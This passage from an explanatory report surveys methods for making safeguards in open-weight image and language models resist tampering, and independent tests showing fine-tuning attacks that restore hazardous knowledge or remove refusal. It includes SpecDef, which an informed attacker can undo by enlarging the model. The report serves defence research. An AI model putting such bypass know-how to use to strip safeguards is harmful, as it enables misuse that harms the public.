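Developers may also need different erasure methods for newer generators. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that UCE works with any design that has linear cross-attention projections. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead treats erasure as a reward to maximise in flow-matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. *Obliviate* (2026) extends erasure to autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence. Stronger erasure greatly reduced image quality in one of those generators.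 The durability of ESD and UCE edits is a poor guide to that of these newer ones.

### Edited weights can reveal what was erased

In *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026), Deng, Li and colleagues compared edited weights with the public originals. This identified the exact set of erased concepts in at least 94% of models in every setting they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1.

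If a developer erases several people who asked for privacy and does not publish their names, comparing the edited weights with the originals might reveal who they were, although the experiments covered objects and styles, not private individuals. The comparison requires the original weights, and anyone who has those can already generate everything the developer erased, so the edit protects only against people who use the edited copy.

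## Can training against tampering make a safeguard last?

Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove by training a model against simulated tampering before release. But no method that outside researchers have tested on language models has both withstood a determined attacker and left the model about as useful as before.

Ordinary refusal training and unlearning shape how the released model behaves, but they aren't designed to control what it does after someone else fine-tunes it. Hardening trains the model so that later attempts to modify it for misuse work poorly. Unlike pretraining data filtering, hardening starts with a model that has already learned the harmful material.

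### The two-level objective

In many hardening methods, the developer tampers with a copy of the model, measures how much harm the copy can do, and adjusts the original so that the same tampering would achieve less. The developer repeats this many times before releasing the original.

In the notation used earlier for survival, let θ be the weights, T a simulated modification, H a score for harm and U a score for usefulness. The developer looks for the weights that minimise

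average over T of H(T(θ)) − λ × U(θ)

where λ sets how much usefulness counts. The objective has two levels because T is itself a training run with its own goal. The inner level fine-tunes the copy towards harm, and the outer level changes θ so that the inner level fails.

Simulating an attack can reveal an ability that a safety edit has only blocked, as the earlier gate example shows. The model's output was g × c, the edit set the gate g to 0, and the attacker's training pushed the output towards 5. With the gate closed, the output is 0 whatever the value of c, so testing the released model can't show whether the ability is intact (c = 5) or missing (c = 0). But one simulated step of the attack moves g to 0.1c, which makes the output 0.1c². That is 2.5 if c = 5, 0.1 if c = 1, and 0 if c = 0. A developer who minimises the output after the simulated step will therefore reduce the ability as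 well as close the gate.

In the example, if a harmless task also depends on c, reducing c damages that task, and the usefulness term pulls c back up. The developer has also simulated only one kind of attack. When g and c are both 0, ordinary training can't start because both slopes are 0, but changing both numbers slightly would let it start.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, proposed this kind of training as a last line of defence for models whose weights become public. A self-destructing model should work well as released but give an attacker no head start on a harmful task. They measured the head start for a given number of training examples as

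best harmful performance from the released weights − best harmful performance from random weights

with the same number of attempts allowed for each. If the result is zero or less, the attacker might as well begin with an untrained network.

Their experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and professional biographies. The useful task was identifying each person's profession, and the task to block was identifying the person's gender. The researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

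The researchers then attacked the hardened model themselves. They ran 50 fine-tuning trials, kept the best result, and repeated the whole search six times. However many examples the attacker had, the model learned to identify gender about as badly as an untrained network, but it could still identify professions. An older method, which removes gender information from the model without simulating any fine-tuning, did not visibly hinder the attacker. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning was enough to harden the model, even though the attacker could take up to 1,000.

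If hardening simply maximises the attacker's error on a question with two possible answers, the model may learn to give the wrong answer every time. An attacker could then get the right one by reversing the model's answer. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker recalibrate its answers before they measured its error, which slightly improved the blocking.

The result is encouraging but narrow, because the developer has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it, and collecting that data could be risky. The researchers also trained the hardened model directly on the useful task, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could still fine-tune it for other harmless purposes.

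### Immunising image generators

*IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) applies the two-level objective to text-to-image models. The inner level fine-tunes the model on pictures of an unwanted concept. The outer level changes the cross-attention layers so that the fine-tuned model does badly on other pictures of the same concept. Completing the inner fine-tuning in every round would take too much computation, so *IMMA* runs one fine-tuning step per round, starting from the previous round's result.

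In the main test, ESD had erased one object from each model. A classifier recognised the erased object in an average of 1.3% of the models' pictures. After LoRA fine-tuning on pictures of the object, the average rose to 45.5% without IMMA and 2.2% with it. For the French horn, the figure after fine-tuning was 80.2% without IMMA and 0.4% with it.

This is more than perfect erasure could achieve, but IMMA also damaged the rest of the model. Recognition of the other nine objects fell from 70.6% to 49.3% on average, and in the model hardened against garbage trucks it fell from 63.8% to 25.5%.

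IMMA was less reliable when Zheng and Yeh used it to stop a model from learning new subjects. With one of the three fine-tuning methods they tried, the model's pictures of two of the ten subjects, a chair and a lighthouse, were closer to the originals with IMMA than without it.

In *GIFT* (July 2025), Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues tried to reduce the damage to other concepts. Their method keeps two levels but uses them differently. The inner level trains on harmless pictures to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The outer level makes the model predict badly on pictures of the unwanted concept and pushes its internal activations for that concept towards random noise. Neither level simulates an attack, so the developer doesn't have to guess how an attacker will fine-tune the model.

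Abdalla and colleagues give a mathematical reason for combining the goals this way. Let P be the loss on harmless pictures, I the immunisation loss, and a and b the sizes of the two steps. A step on P followed by a step on I changes the weights by approximately

−a∇P − b∇I + ab(∇²I)∇P

where ∇ is the slope of a loss and ∇² its curvature. The first two terms are what the developer would get by adding the two losses together. The researchers credit the third with keeping the goals from working against each other. But the same term appears in any training that alternates between two losses, so the case for GIFT has to rest on its results.

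Those results show that GIFT is a compromise between resisting fine-tuning and preserving other concepts. In one test, a model with Van Gogh's style erased by ESD regained the style within about 100 steps of fine-tuning. The GIFT model resisted until about step 600. After that it could produce pictures much like its training images, but it still couldn't paint a cat in the style when asked. The IMMA model resisted throughout the test, producing only noise, but IMMA did more harm to other concepts. Over 26 objects, GIFT's average resistance was between IMMA's and an unhardened model's.

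Both methods mainly harden a model against one concept at a time, although Zheng and Yeh report preliminary results with several. A developer who wants to keep a hundred celebrities out of a model therefore can't yet rely on either. The figures for both methods come from the researchers who designed them.

### How TAR works

The most closely examined attempt to harden a language model is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Its version for hazardous knowledge works like this:

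1. The developer first adds an ordinary safeguard, which pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards random vectors, much as RMU does.
2. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 64 steps. The training data varies from one simulated attack to the next.
3. A tamper-resistance loss measures how well the copy can now predict hazardous text.
4. A retain loss measures how well the original predicts ordinary text, and how far its activations on that text have moved since step 1.
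5. The developer adjusts the original to reduce both losses, then returns to step 2. The researchers did this 750 times.

In symbols, TAR minimises

λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

Step 5 is hard to do exactly because the developer would need to know how a small change to the original affects the copy after the simulated attack's 64 steps. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose a weight is 2 in the original and the simulated attack moves it to 5. If the tamper-resistance loss would be lower with the copy's weight slightly below 5, TAR makes the original weight slightly smaller, as if the attack would always add 3. The adjustment is approximate because an attack that started from different weights would not add exactly 3.

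The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues had tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues did the same with a language model, the error shot up in the first few steps of the simulated attack but stayed low in the later ones, so the attacker soon recovered. They got better results by maximising entropy,

−Σ p log p

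where p is the probability the model gives to each possible next token. Entropy is highest when the model considers every token equally likely, which means it has no idea what comes next. With this loss, the resistance eventually lasted through all 64 steps.

### TAR's original results

Tamirisa and colleagues hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately for each of three hazardous subjects, then attacked each model with 24 to 26 fine-tuning variants. The table gives average accuracy on the WMDP questions after tampering, where guessing scores 25%. The last column shows how TAR changed accuracy on general knowledge questions before any tampering.

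| Subject | No safeguard | RMU, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

By this measure, TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered general knowledge accuracy by about 11 percentage points. TAR also failed against some attacks. In biology, four of the 26 raised accuracy to 60% or more. An attacker who tried all 26 would keep the best result, so the average across attacks would be irrelevant. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less dependable against methods that need little compute, such as LoRA, and against some training settings unlike those they had simulated.

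Using TAR to protect refusal gave weaker results. After tampering, the hardened model complied with 63.9% of harmful test prompts on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained model. The hardened model scored 6.3 on a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model.

The claims for TAR became more modest. In its 2024 abstract, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning, and the tests included attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the version published in 2025, the abstract claims resistance to hundreds of steps, and the attacks use 500 by default.

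### Other ways to harden a language model

Several methods disturb the model's internal activations during training instead of simulating a fine-tuning run. Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, train a model so that harmful requests produce activations at right angles to the ones they produced before, which the later layers can't use to write a harmful answer. Circuit breakers protect well against jailbreak prompts, but they did not protect against fine-tuning when Tamirisa and colleagues tested them. After tampering, a model with circuit breakers complied with 84.8% of harmful prompts, more than the ordinary refusal-trained model did.

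Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations in ways likely to bring out harmful behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite the changes. Fine-tuning also shifts a model's activations, so this training might help against it too. A related method, ReFAT, simulates an attacker who disables refusal inside the model and trains the model to refuse anyway.

Some recent methods use a different form of self-destruction. Henderson's version tries to keep the harmful task difficult to learn. SDD, or self-degraded defence (unrelated to the image-erasure method with the same initials), instead aims to make malicious fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. The attacker would get a model that complies with every request but is too incompetent to help. Someone who counted only refusals would therefore think the defence had failed.

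### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested two hardened models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which first appeared in December 2024. They tested TAR's biology model and a model trained with RepNoise, a method by Domenic Rosati and colleagues that pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise in every layer. Rosati and colleagues had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

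Both teams had claimed resistance only to fine-tuning, so Qi and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. They found that small changes to the test could overturn the results.

In the original test of RepNoise, the training examples always came in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run made the model about as harmful as one without RepNoise. They then repeated three attacks from the TAR study. Two of these had originally left accuracy on WMDP-Bio near guessing, and the third had raised it to about 45%. For each of the three attacks, the best of five new runs exceeded 60%.

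The original figures were within the range of the new runs, so the first tests had not been wrong, but they had included too few attempts. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A single test will probably suggest that the defence holds, but an attacker who runs the attack ten times has a chance of

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

of succeeding at least once.

Attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced both teams' custom training code with a widely used equivalent. Minor changes to the training settings had a similar effect on TAR.

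The first public version of the TAR model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard test format. It scored above 45% when the researchers asked the same questions in Llama 3's chat format and had either a person or GPT-4o pick out the answer from the full reply. They had not tampered with the model, so the standard test had missed knowledge that an ordinary user could reach.

A second version of the model no longer had this weakness, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions, which would be a serious fault for a clinic or a biology teacher. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR lowered performance on a wider range of tasks than the original study covered, and that the hardened model answered some harmful requests that the original Llama would have refused.

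### Had hardening removed anything?

The retest also suggests that hardening can hide an ability better without removing it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. When they fine-tuned the TAR model on text that the method was designed to leave alone, it largely regained its accuracy on hazardous biology, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

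TAR did make some attacks fail. In those runs, Qi and colleagues found that the model's error jumped in the first few steps because the hardened weights produced extremely large updates. They suspect that these updates damaged the model, and that the attacks failed more because of this instability than because the model lacked the knowledge. In terms of the toy example, the developer may have found weights that keep the ability but make one kind of training go wrong.

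This would also explain why TAR seemed to generalise well. In the 2024 version, Tamirisa and colleagues showed an attack whose error never fell far in 1,000 steps, although they had simulated only 64. If the first few steps break the model, a thousand more of the same kind may not repair it. In that case, the failure of one long attack is weak evidence that a different attack would also fail.

Qi and colleagues also object to how the 2024 version counted attacks. It reported an average over 28 "adversaries" in biology, but 20 of them fine-tuned the model on the same data with different settings, so the number made the test seem more varied than it was. They suggest that developers of defences follow the makers of safes, who get their products certified against limited threats. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a restricted set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the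 rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks.

The retest covers only two methods, and Qi and colleagues say that both might be improved. They do not oppose the approach. One of them, Peter Henderson, led the work on self-destructing models, and Tamirisa and colleagues thank him, Qi and three others from the team for useful discussions. The published version of the TAR study averages each attack over three runs, which makes its figures less dependent on luck but understates the best run's result.

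### Hardened models in TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models in TamperBench, which automatically searches for the most harmful result that keeps at least 90% of a model's general ability. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each hardened with a different method: circuit breakers, an extension of circuit breakers called CRL, latent adversarial training, ReFAT and TAR. The researchers used the weights published by each method's developers, so errors in reproducing a method can't explain a poor result.

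TAR was the only method that clearly reduced harm in the worst case, lowering the highest StrongREJECT score by 0.12, from 0.88 to about 0.76. But it also lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score before tampering by 60%, from 0.45 for the unhardened model to about 0.18, where guessing would score 0.10. Answers in the wrong format accounted for 8 percentage points of this loss, and wrong answers accounted for the rest. Some of the reduction in harm may therefore come from the model being less capable.

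CRL preserved general ability and gave some protection against accidental damage to the safeguard. After harmless fine-tuning, the CRL model averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unhardened model, but both averaged 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

Hossain and colleagues then reimplemented seven hardening methods and applied each to three models, which gave them 21 more hardened models to attack. None of the methods withstood the full set of attacks:

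- Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harm from malicious tampering within 0.04 of the unhardened level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B.
- TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two models.
- CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm.

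For these 21 models, Hossain and colleagues used the default settings from each method's original paper. But a defence may need tuning to each model, just as an attack does, and the methods' designers had weaker attackers in mind. The researchers therefore ran another experiment with two of the methods, Booster and a variant of TAR. Booster, a relative of the two-level approach, trains a model so that a simulated harmful update has less effect. The researchers searched for the best settings for each defence against a weak attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. Then they searched again for the best attack on each hardened model.

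Tuning helped against the weak attack. Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. The TAR variant lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuned defences also did less damage to general ability in five of the six cases. But against the full-strength attack, every hardened model scored at least 0.82, with or without tuning.

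### A second comparison

*TamperTest* (2026) reaches a similar result with its tamper resistance integral. At each step t of an attack, it multiplies a safety score S, the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, by a capability score C, its average accuracy on three general tests. The integral adds these products up:

TRI = ∫ S(t) × C(t) dt

A model therefore scores well only if it is safe and capable at the same time. The table gives results, averaged over 500 steps of fine-tuning, for some of the eleven models tested.

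| Model | Hardening | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent adversarial training | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | Circuit breakers | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | About 0.15 |

Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model without any added hardening, scored highest. The Llama model hardened with latent adversarial training came out 0.005 ahead of the unhardened Llama, but that gap means little when each test has only 100 questions. The two models also come from different Llama releases.

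TAR came last of the eleven because its capability score averaged only 0.144. Its safety score of 0.917 is poor evidence that it removed the hazardous knowledge. A model guessing on four-choice questions would have a safety score of 0.75, and a model that gets far fewer answers right than guessing would has probably stopped giving usable answers.

### What is partial resistance worth?

A defence that fails against a determined attacker may still protect people who weaken a safeguard by accident. Qi and colleagues make this point, and say that resistance to harmless fine-tuning would be real progress if developers claimed no more than that. The results for CRL and Booster give some support to this view. Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer-service model on old chat logs and fails to notice that a few contain abuse or advice on fraud. This training would resemble TamperBench's weak attack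 more than its strong one, so a well-tuned defence might preserve most of the model's refusals.

Kim and colleagues showed that careful fine-tuning can also preserve refusal, but this depends on the company knowing about the problem and caring enough to deal with it. Hardening requires no help from the user. However, Booster's results differed so much between Qwen and Llama that a developer would probably have to test the defence on each model.

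Partial resistance may also deter people who want to misuse a model but won't put in much effort. Henderson and colleagues wanted hardening to make misuse take more data, computation and skill. They never expected it to stop everyone, and wanted to combine it with other measures such as licences and restricted access. This argument is weaker for a popular open-weight model, because attackers share the models they modify, and later users don't need the extra data, computation or skill.

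The other main reply is that developers can train against more kinds of modification. Tamirisa and colleagues found that they could fix particular weaknesses in TAR by adding the relevant attacks to its training, and they expected future work to fix the remaining ones easily. IMMA offers some evidence that a model can also resist methods it wasn't trained against. When Zheng and Yeh trained an image model to resist one method of personalisation, it also resisted another.

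But developers have to make repairs of this kind before release, so they have to anticipate the right kinds of attack. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is not enough, because users can manipulate prompts or internal activations with far fewer resources and without training the model.

Hardening a model against each additional kind of attack also takes more computation, and may make the model even less useful. TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score by about 11 points while defending against fine-tuning alone, in one hazardous subject at a time. Nobody has shown how much a model would lose if its developer hardened it against every known kind of tampering in several subjects at once.

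Most of these tests also don't measure whether hardening makes a model harder to adapt for harmless uses. People download open weights largely to adapt them, but the usefulness term in the two-level objective normally covers only the model as released. A hardened model could answer questions well and still be difficult to fine-tune for medical notes or a minority language. Zheng and Yeh checked for this and found that IMMA interfered less with learning other subjects than with learning the blocked one. But when Abdalla and colleagues used IMMA to harden a model against sexual images, the model also became much worse at learning harmless subjects.

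## Is there a limit to what any edit to finished weights can guarantee?

Someone who can train an equivalent model from scratch has no need of an edited one. However well an edit works, the attacker's cost is therefore at most

min(cost of undoing the edit, cost of training an equivalent model)

Some fine-tuning attacks cost tens of dollars, while pretraining the larger gpt-oss model would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 per processor hour. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), tamper-resistant training aims to bring the effort of removing a safeguard closer to that of full retraining.

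In practice the limit may be lower, because an attacker who wants help with one task may need only a small specialised model, or may find a comparable model that never had the safeguard. The limit also falls as computing gets cheaper.

### Slowing training by raising curvature

In February 2026, Rosati and colleagues studied how close an edit could come to this ceiling by making later training slow, which they call convergence-rate control. They considered three methods. A developer could leave the model at a point where training cannot improve it, but such points are rare in large networks and hard to find. The developer could also move the weights far from any that suit the attacker, but a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks. The third option is to change the curvature of the loss.

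If the loss is the height of a landscape, the weights are a position in it, and curvature is how quickly the slope changes. The smoothness constant L limits the curvature, so that between any two positions the slope changes by at most L times the distance between them. Each training step moves the weights downhill by the slope times a learning rate. Where curvature is high, a long step overshoots the valley floor and lands higher up the other side, so the learning rate has to stay below about 2/L. The usual choice in theory is 1/L.

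A small learning rate slows progress most when the loss landscape is steep in one direction and gentle in another. Suppose the curvature is L across a valley and 1 along it. With a learning rate of 1/L, each step covers 1/L of the remaining distance along the valley. Halving that distance takes 7 steps if L = 10 and 693 if L = 1,000.

Accelerated descent carries some momentum from one step to the next and is usually faster. It is certain to bring the loss within ε of its minimum after

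steps ≥ √(2L × distance² / ε) − 1

where the distance is between the starting weights and the best ones. With a distance of 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives about 44 steps for L = 10 and about 446 for L = 1,000. Multiplying the curvature by 100 therefore multiplies the steps by about 10.

The formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which a real network has at best near a good solution. It also gives a number of steps that is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. No method that uses only slopes can do much better on the hardest bowl-shaped losses, but a particular model may be easier to train. A large L alone therefore doesn't prove that an attacker will be slow.

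Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, proposed making harmful fine-tuning difficult by controlling the ratio of the loss's highest curvature to its lowest, and gave a theory for linear models. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, point out that the harmful loss can still fall quickly if the slope near the released weights is steep. Their method raises the ratio and also flattens the slope for harmful data, so that each training step helps the attacker little. High curvature in other directions should then stop the attacker from compensating with longer steps.

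### How SpecDef works

Rosati and colleagues built SpecDef (spectral deformation) to raise curvature without changing what the model does. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. In a few layers, SpecDef multiplies some of the largest singular values by a large number. Next to each of these layers, it adds another that shrinks the result by the same factor.

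For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by 1 and then by 3. SpecDef might change the two weights to 1,000 and 0.003, whose product is still 3. If the input is 1 and the loss is half the squared error, the curvature with respect to the second weight is the square of the first weight. This curvature rises from 1 to 1,000,000, so the learning rate has to stay below about two millionths. At that rate, most of the other weights in a large network would barely move.

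Applying the edit to ten layers of the smaller gpt-oss model takes less than 15 seconds. Even with a multiplier of a billion, a Llama model's scores on general tests changed by no more than about one point.

The researchers added SpecDef, with a multiplier of 10,000, to the ELM model from the relearning tests described earlier. Every run then broke the model, meaning that it became at least twice as bad at predicting ordinary text by a standard measure, and accuracy on WMDP-Bio stayed at about 0.2. Protecting refusal required a larger multiplier, because some harmful fine-tuning runs still succeeded at 10,000. All of them broke the model at 1 million.

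SpecDef also worked on an image generator from which ESD had erased nudity. After LoRA fine-tuning meant to restore the nudity, a detector counted 311 instances of it in the test pictures with ESD alone, 128 with IMMA and none with SpecDef. Optimisers designed to cope with uneven curvature did not overcome the defence at high multipliers.

However, SpecDef also blocks harmless training, so a hospital could use the model as published but could not fine-tune it on its own notes.

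### The limit theorem

SpecDef's designers also proved that it can't stop an informed attacker. Let M be the largest singular value in the protected model. Their theorem shows that an attacker can reduce it to

M^(1/k)

without changing the model's outputs, by accepting a model up to about k times as large. The cost of restoring fast training therefore grows in proportion to k.

This favours the attacker. If M is 1,000,000, a model twice as large reduces it to 1,000, one three times as large to 100, and one six times as large to 10. The developer can square M with almost no extra work, but this only doubles the k the attacker needs.

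Rosati and colleagues tested the theorem on a language model with 360 million parameters. Undoing a multiplier of 100,000 required a model about 4 times as large, and undoing one of 10 million required a model about 10 times as large. With the larger multiplier, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. If a large model behaved similarly, an attack that used to cost tens of dollars might cost hundreds, which is still far less than the millions needed for pretraining.

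The theorem and the argument built on it rest on several assumptions:

- The attacker has all the weights, knows that the developer raised the curvature, and can afford to train the enlarged model. Attackers who could train a model from scratch, or copy the original's abilities into a new one, are outside the analysis because they don't need to undo the edit.
- The network consists of weight matrices joined by functions that do not greatly amplify their inputs, and the data have a limited size. The researchers argue that common designs, including transformers, meet similar conditions.
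- The defence leaves the model's outputs almost unchanged and works by raising curvature, with no fixed limit on how high it can go.

The researchers prove that, under these conditions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit. An attacker with the weights can reverse changes to those matrices. The result applies to SpecDef and any other defence that slows training by enlarging singular values.

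Rosati and colleagues sometimes state their conclusion more broadly, applying it to any method that tries to maximise the time needed for harmful training. They are more cautious when analysing older defences. They found that the singular values of models treated with TAR, RMU or RepNoise were close to those of the original model, so these methods were not slowing training in the way the theorem describes. The methods failed when outsiders attacked them, but the theorem doesn't explain why, nor does it show that every later method must fail.

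### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the speed of training and assumes that the attacker has suitable data. If an edit really removed specialised knowledge, the attacker would have to find that knowledge elsewhere before training could restore it.

But removing knowledge does not guarantee slow recovery either. Under the exact definition of removal, the edited model reveals nothing about the missing answer. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) constructs a case in which a model meets this definition but still recovers the answer in a single training step.

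A one-weight model shows how this can happen. Suppose the correct answer is y, the weight w starts at 0 whatever y is, and the loss is ½(w − y)². Nobody can learn y by inspecting the starting weight. But once the training data supplies y, the slope of the loss at w = 0 is −y, so one gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves the weight exactly to y.

A guarantee of slow recovery therefore has to cover how the model responds to training as well as what it contains at release. Rosati and colleagues present this as a missing requirement, but do not prove that no edit could meet it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls research on mathematically verifiable security limits for AI models promising, but notes that researchers have not demonstrated such limits on frontier models.

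### Accidents and attackers

Rosati and colleagues distinguish a "safety" setting, where the aim is only to prevent accidents, from a "security" setting, where the safeguard has to withstand motivated attackers, who differ in skill and budget. This is much like the earlier distinction between careless and malicious modifiers.

The limit theorem matters much less for safety than for security. A company that doesn't know about the defence will not enlarge its model to get around it, so a method that slows ordinary training may be enough for safety. For security, the researchers expect slower training to deter only attackers with little skill or money. It would not stop a government from developing a weapon.

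SpecDef is an awkward fit even for safety. It stops a company from accidentally weakening the safeguard, but only by stopping the company from adapting the model at all. Many users would probably choose another model over one that breaks whenever they train it. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future methods could slow training only on particular kinds of data, which would make this use more practical.

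### Holding one narrow point in place

Another approach is to find a part of the model that every harmful answer must pass through. Lu, Sha and colleagues argue in *Safety Anchor* (2026) that many defences fail because a large network can produce the same behaviour in too many ways. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights close to the originals. Between steps 60 and 600, the share of harmful replies rose from 8% to 73%, although the distance from the original weights hardly changed.

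They therefore constrain the last internal state before the model chooses a token. If h is that state and w is the vector for a possible next token, the token's score is the product h · w. However the earlier layers change, a harmful word can win only if h moves towards it. During fine-tuning, their method minimises

task loss + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

where x is one of a few harmful requests, h₀ is the state in the original, refusing model, and λ sets the strength of the constraint.

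The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four ordinary tasks, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. On average, 70.7% of replies to harmful requests were harmful after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 5.7% with the constraint. Performance on the four tasks was about the same. In a further test on one of the tasks, the constraint needed only a single harmful request to hold the share of harmful replies to about 6%. Constraining an earlier layer worked badly because the later layers could still rebuild a harmful answer.

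This does not overcome the limits on open weights, because the constraint is part of the training process, not the released model. Lu and colleagues designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers. Such a company can add the second term to every training run, but someone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

### Releasing most of the weights

A developer could instead let users train most of the weights but keep control of a small safety component by freezing it, encrypting it or protecting it in some other way. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a partly protected open-weight release.

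Their component sits after the last main layer and acts as a one-way gate. Information passes forward normally, so the model's answers stay the same. In training, however, a correction signal also has to travel backwards to tell the earlier layers how to change, and the gate blocks this signal for harmful examples. To recognise them, it calculates

r = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

where h is the model's internal state and W is a fixed matrix that nearly cancels the states produced by known harmful examples. The gate blocks the signal if r is at or below a threshold.

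Suppose harmful examples produce states such as (3, 0), and W keeps only the second number. Then hW is (0, 0), r is 0, and the model learns nothing from the example. A harmless example with state (3, 4) gives r = 4/5, which is above the threshold, so the model trains on it.

Huang and colleagues tested two models on three collections of harmful requests. In all six cases, harmful fine-tuning left the rate of harmful answers unchanged. On one collection, the rate for Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 1%, compared with 74% without a defence. But the developers had used the attacker's training examples to build the gate or set its threshold, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker with unfamiliar data.

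The gate also blocked some harmless examples, including 21% of those in the hardest collection for the Qwen model and 31% for Llama. Part of the problem is that W can exactly cancel only a limited variety of harmful states, between 13 and 91 examples in these tests, depending on the model and the collection. An approximate version handles more, but harmful and harmless examples become harder to separate as the number grows. The gate can also fail when no one is trying to remove it. When the researchers trained the Qwen model on unfamiliar harmless data with large updates, the share of harmful examples blocked fell from 100% to zero.

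The bigger limitation is that Huang and colleagues exclude attackers who delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part. They argue that doing so would take much more resources than ordinary fine-tuning, but they do not measure the difference. Users can change any number in an ordinary weights file, so the developer needs another way to protect the gate. The researchers suggest merging it with neighbouring parts of the model, and describe their own attempt as preliminary.

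*Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes other ways to let people run a model without giving them its original weights. One is to publish a transformed version that produces the same outputs, and another is to lock the network to particular hardware. Rosati and colleagues also consider hardware checks and encryption possible routes to real security. All of these make open weights less useful, because outsiders can no longer inspect and change every part of the model.

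## Does leaving material out of training last longer than removing it afterwards?

Leaving material out of training usually lasts longer than removing it afterwards. A model that never learned the material has no hidden ability for fine-tuning to restore, so an attacker has to teach it from the beginning. In the largest public test, models trained this way withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-hoc safeguards. But filtering pretraining data doesn't make the material harder to learn, and in a smaller test the advantage disappeared after very little training.

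### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. They wanted the filtered models to lack the biology that WMDP-Bio covers. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for 6,178 scientific terms, which another language model had picked out of papers on the unwanted topics. It accepted any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of documents passed at this stage, at almost no cost.
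2. A classifier, trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, read the remaining documents and decided which to drop.

Building and running both stages took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and most of that went into preparing examples for the classifier.

The keyword search is crude on its own. On one test collection it caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were about the unwanted topics. Its terms included "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", which appear in much ordinary medical writing.

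The researchers focused on two versions of the filter. The strong version dropped every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of the main training collection and 9.4% of a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end of training. The weak version filtered the main collection the same way but used the classifier on the smaller collection, which removed only 5.0% of it.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered datasets included some documents twice to reach the same total.

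### What the filtered models knew

The table shows accuracy before any tampering. General ability is the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

| Filter | WMDP-Bio, all questions | Without guessable questions | Answers rated separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
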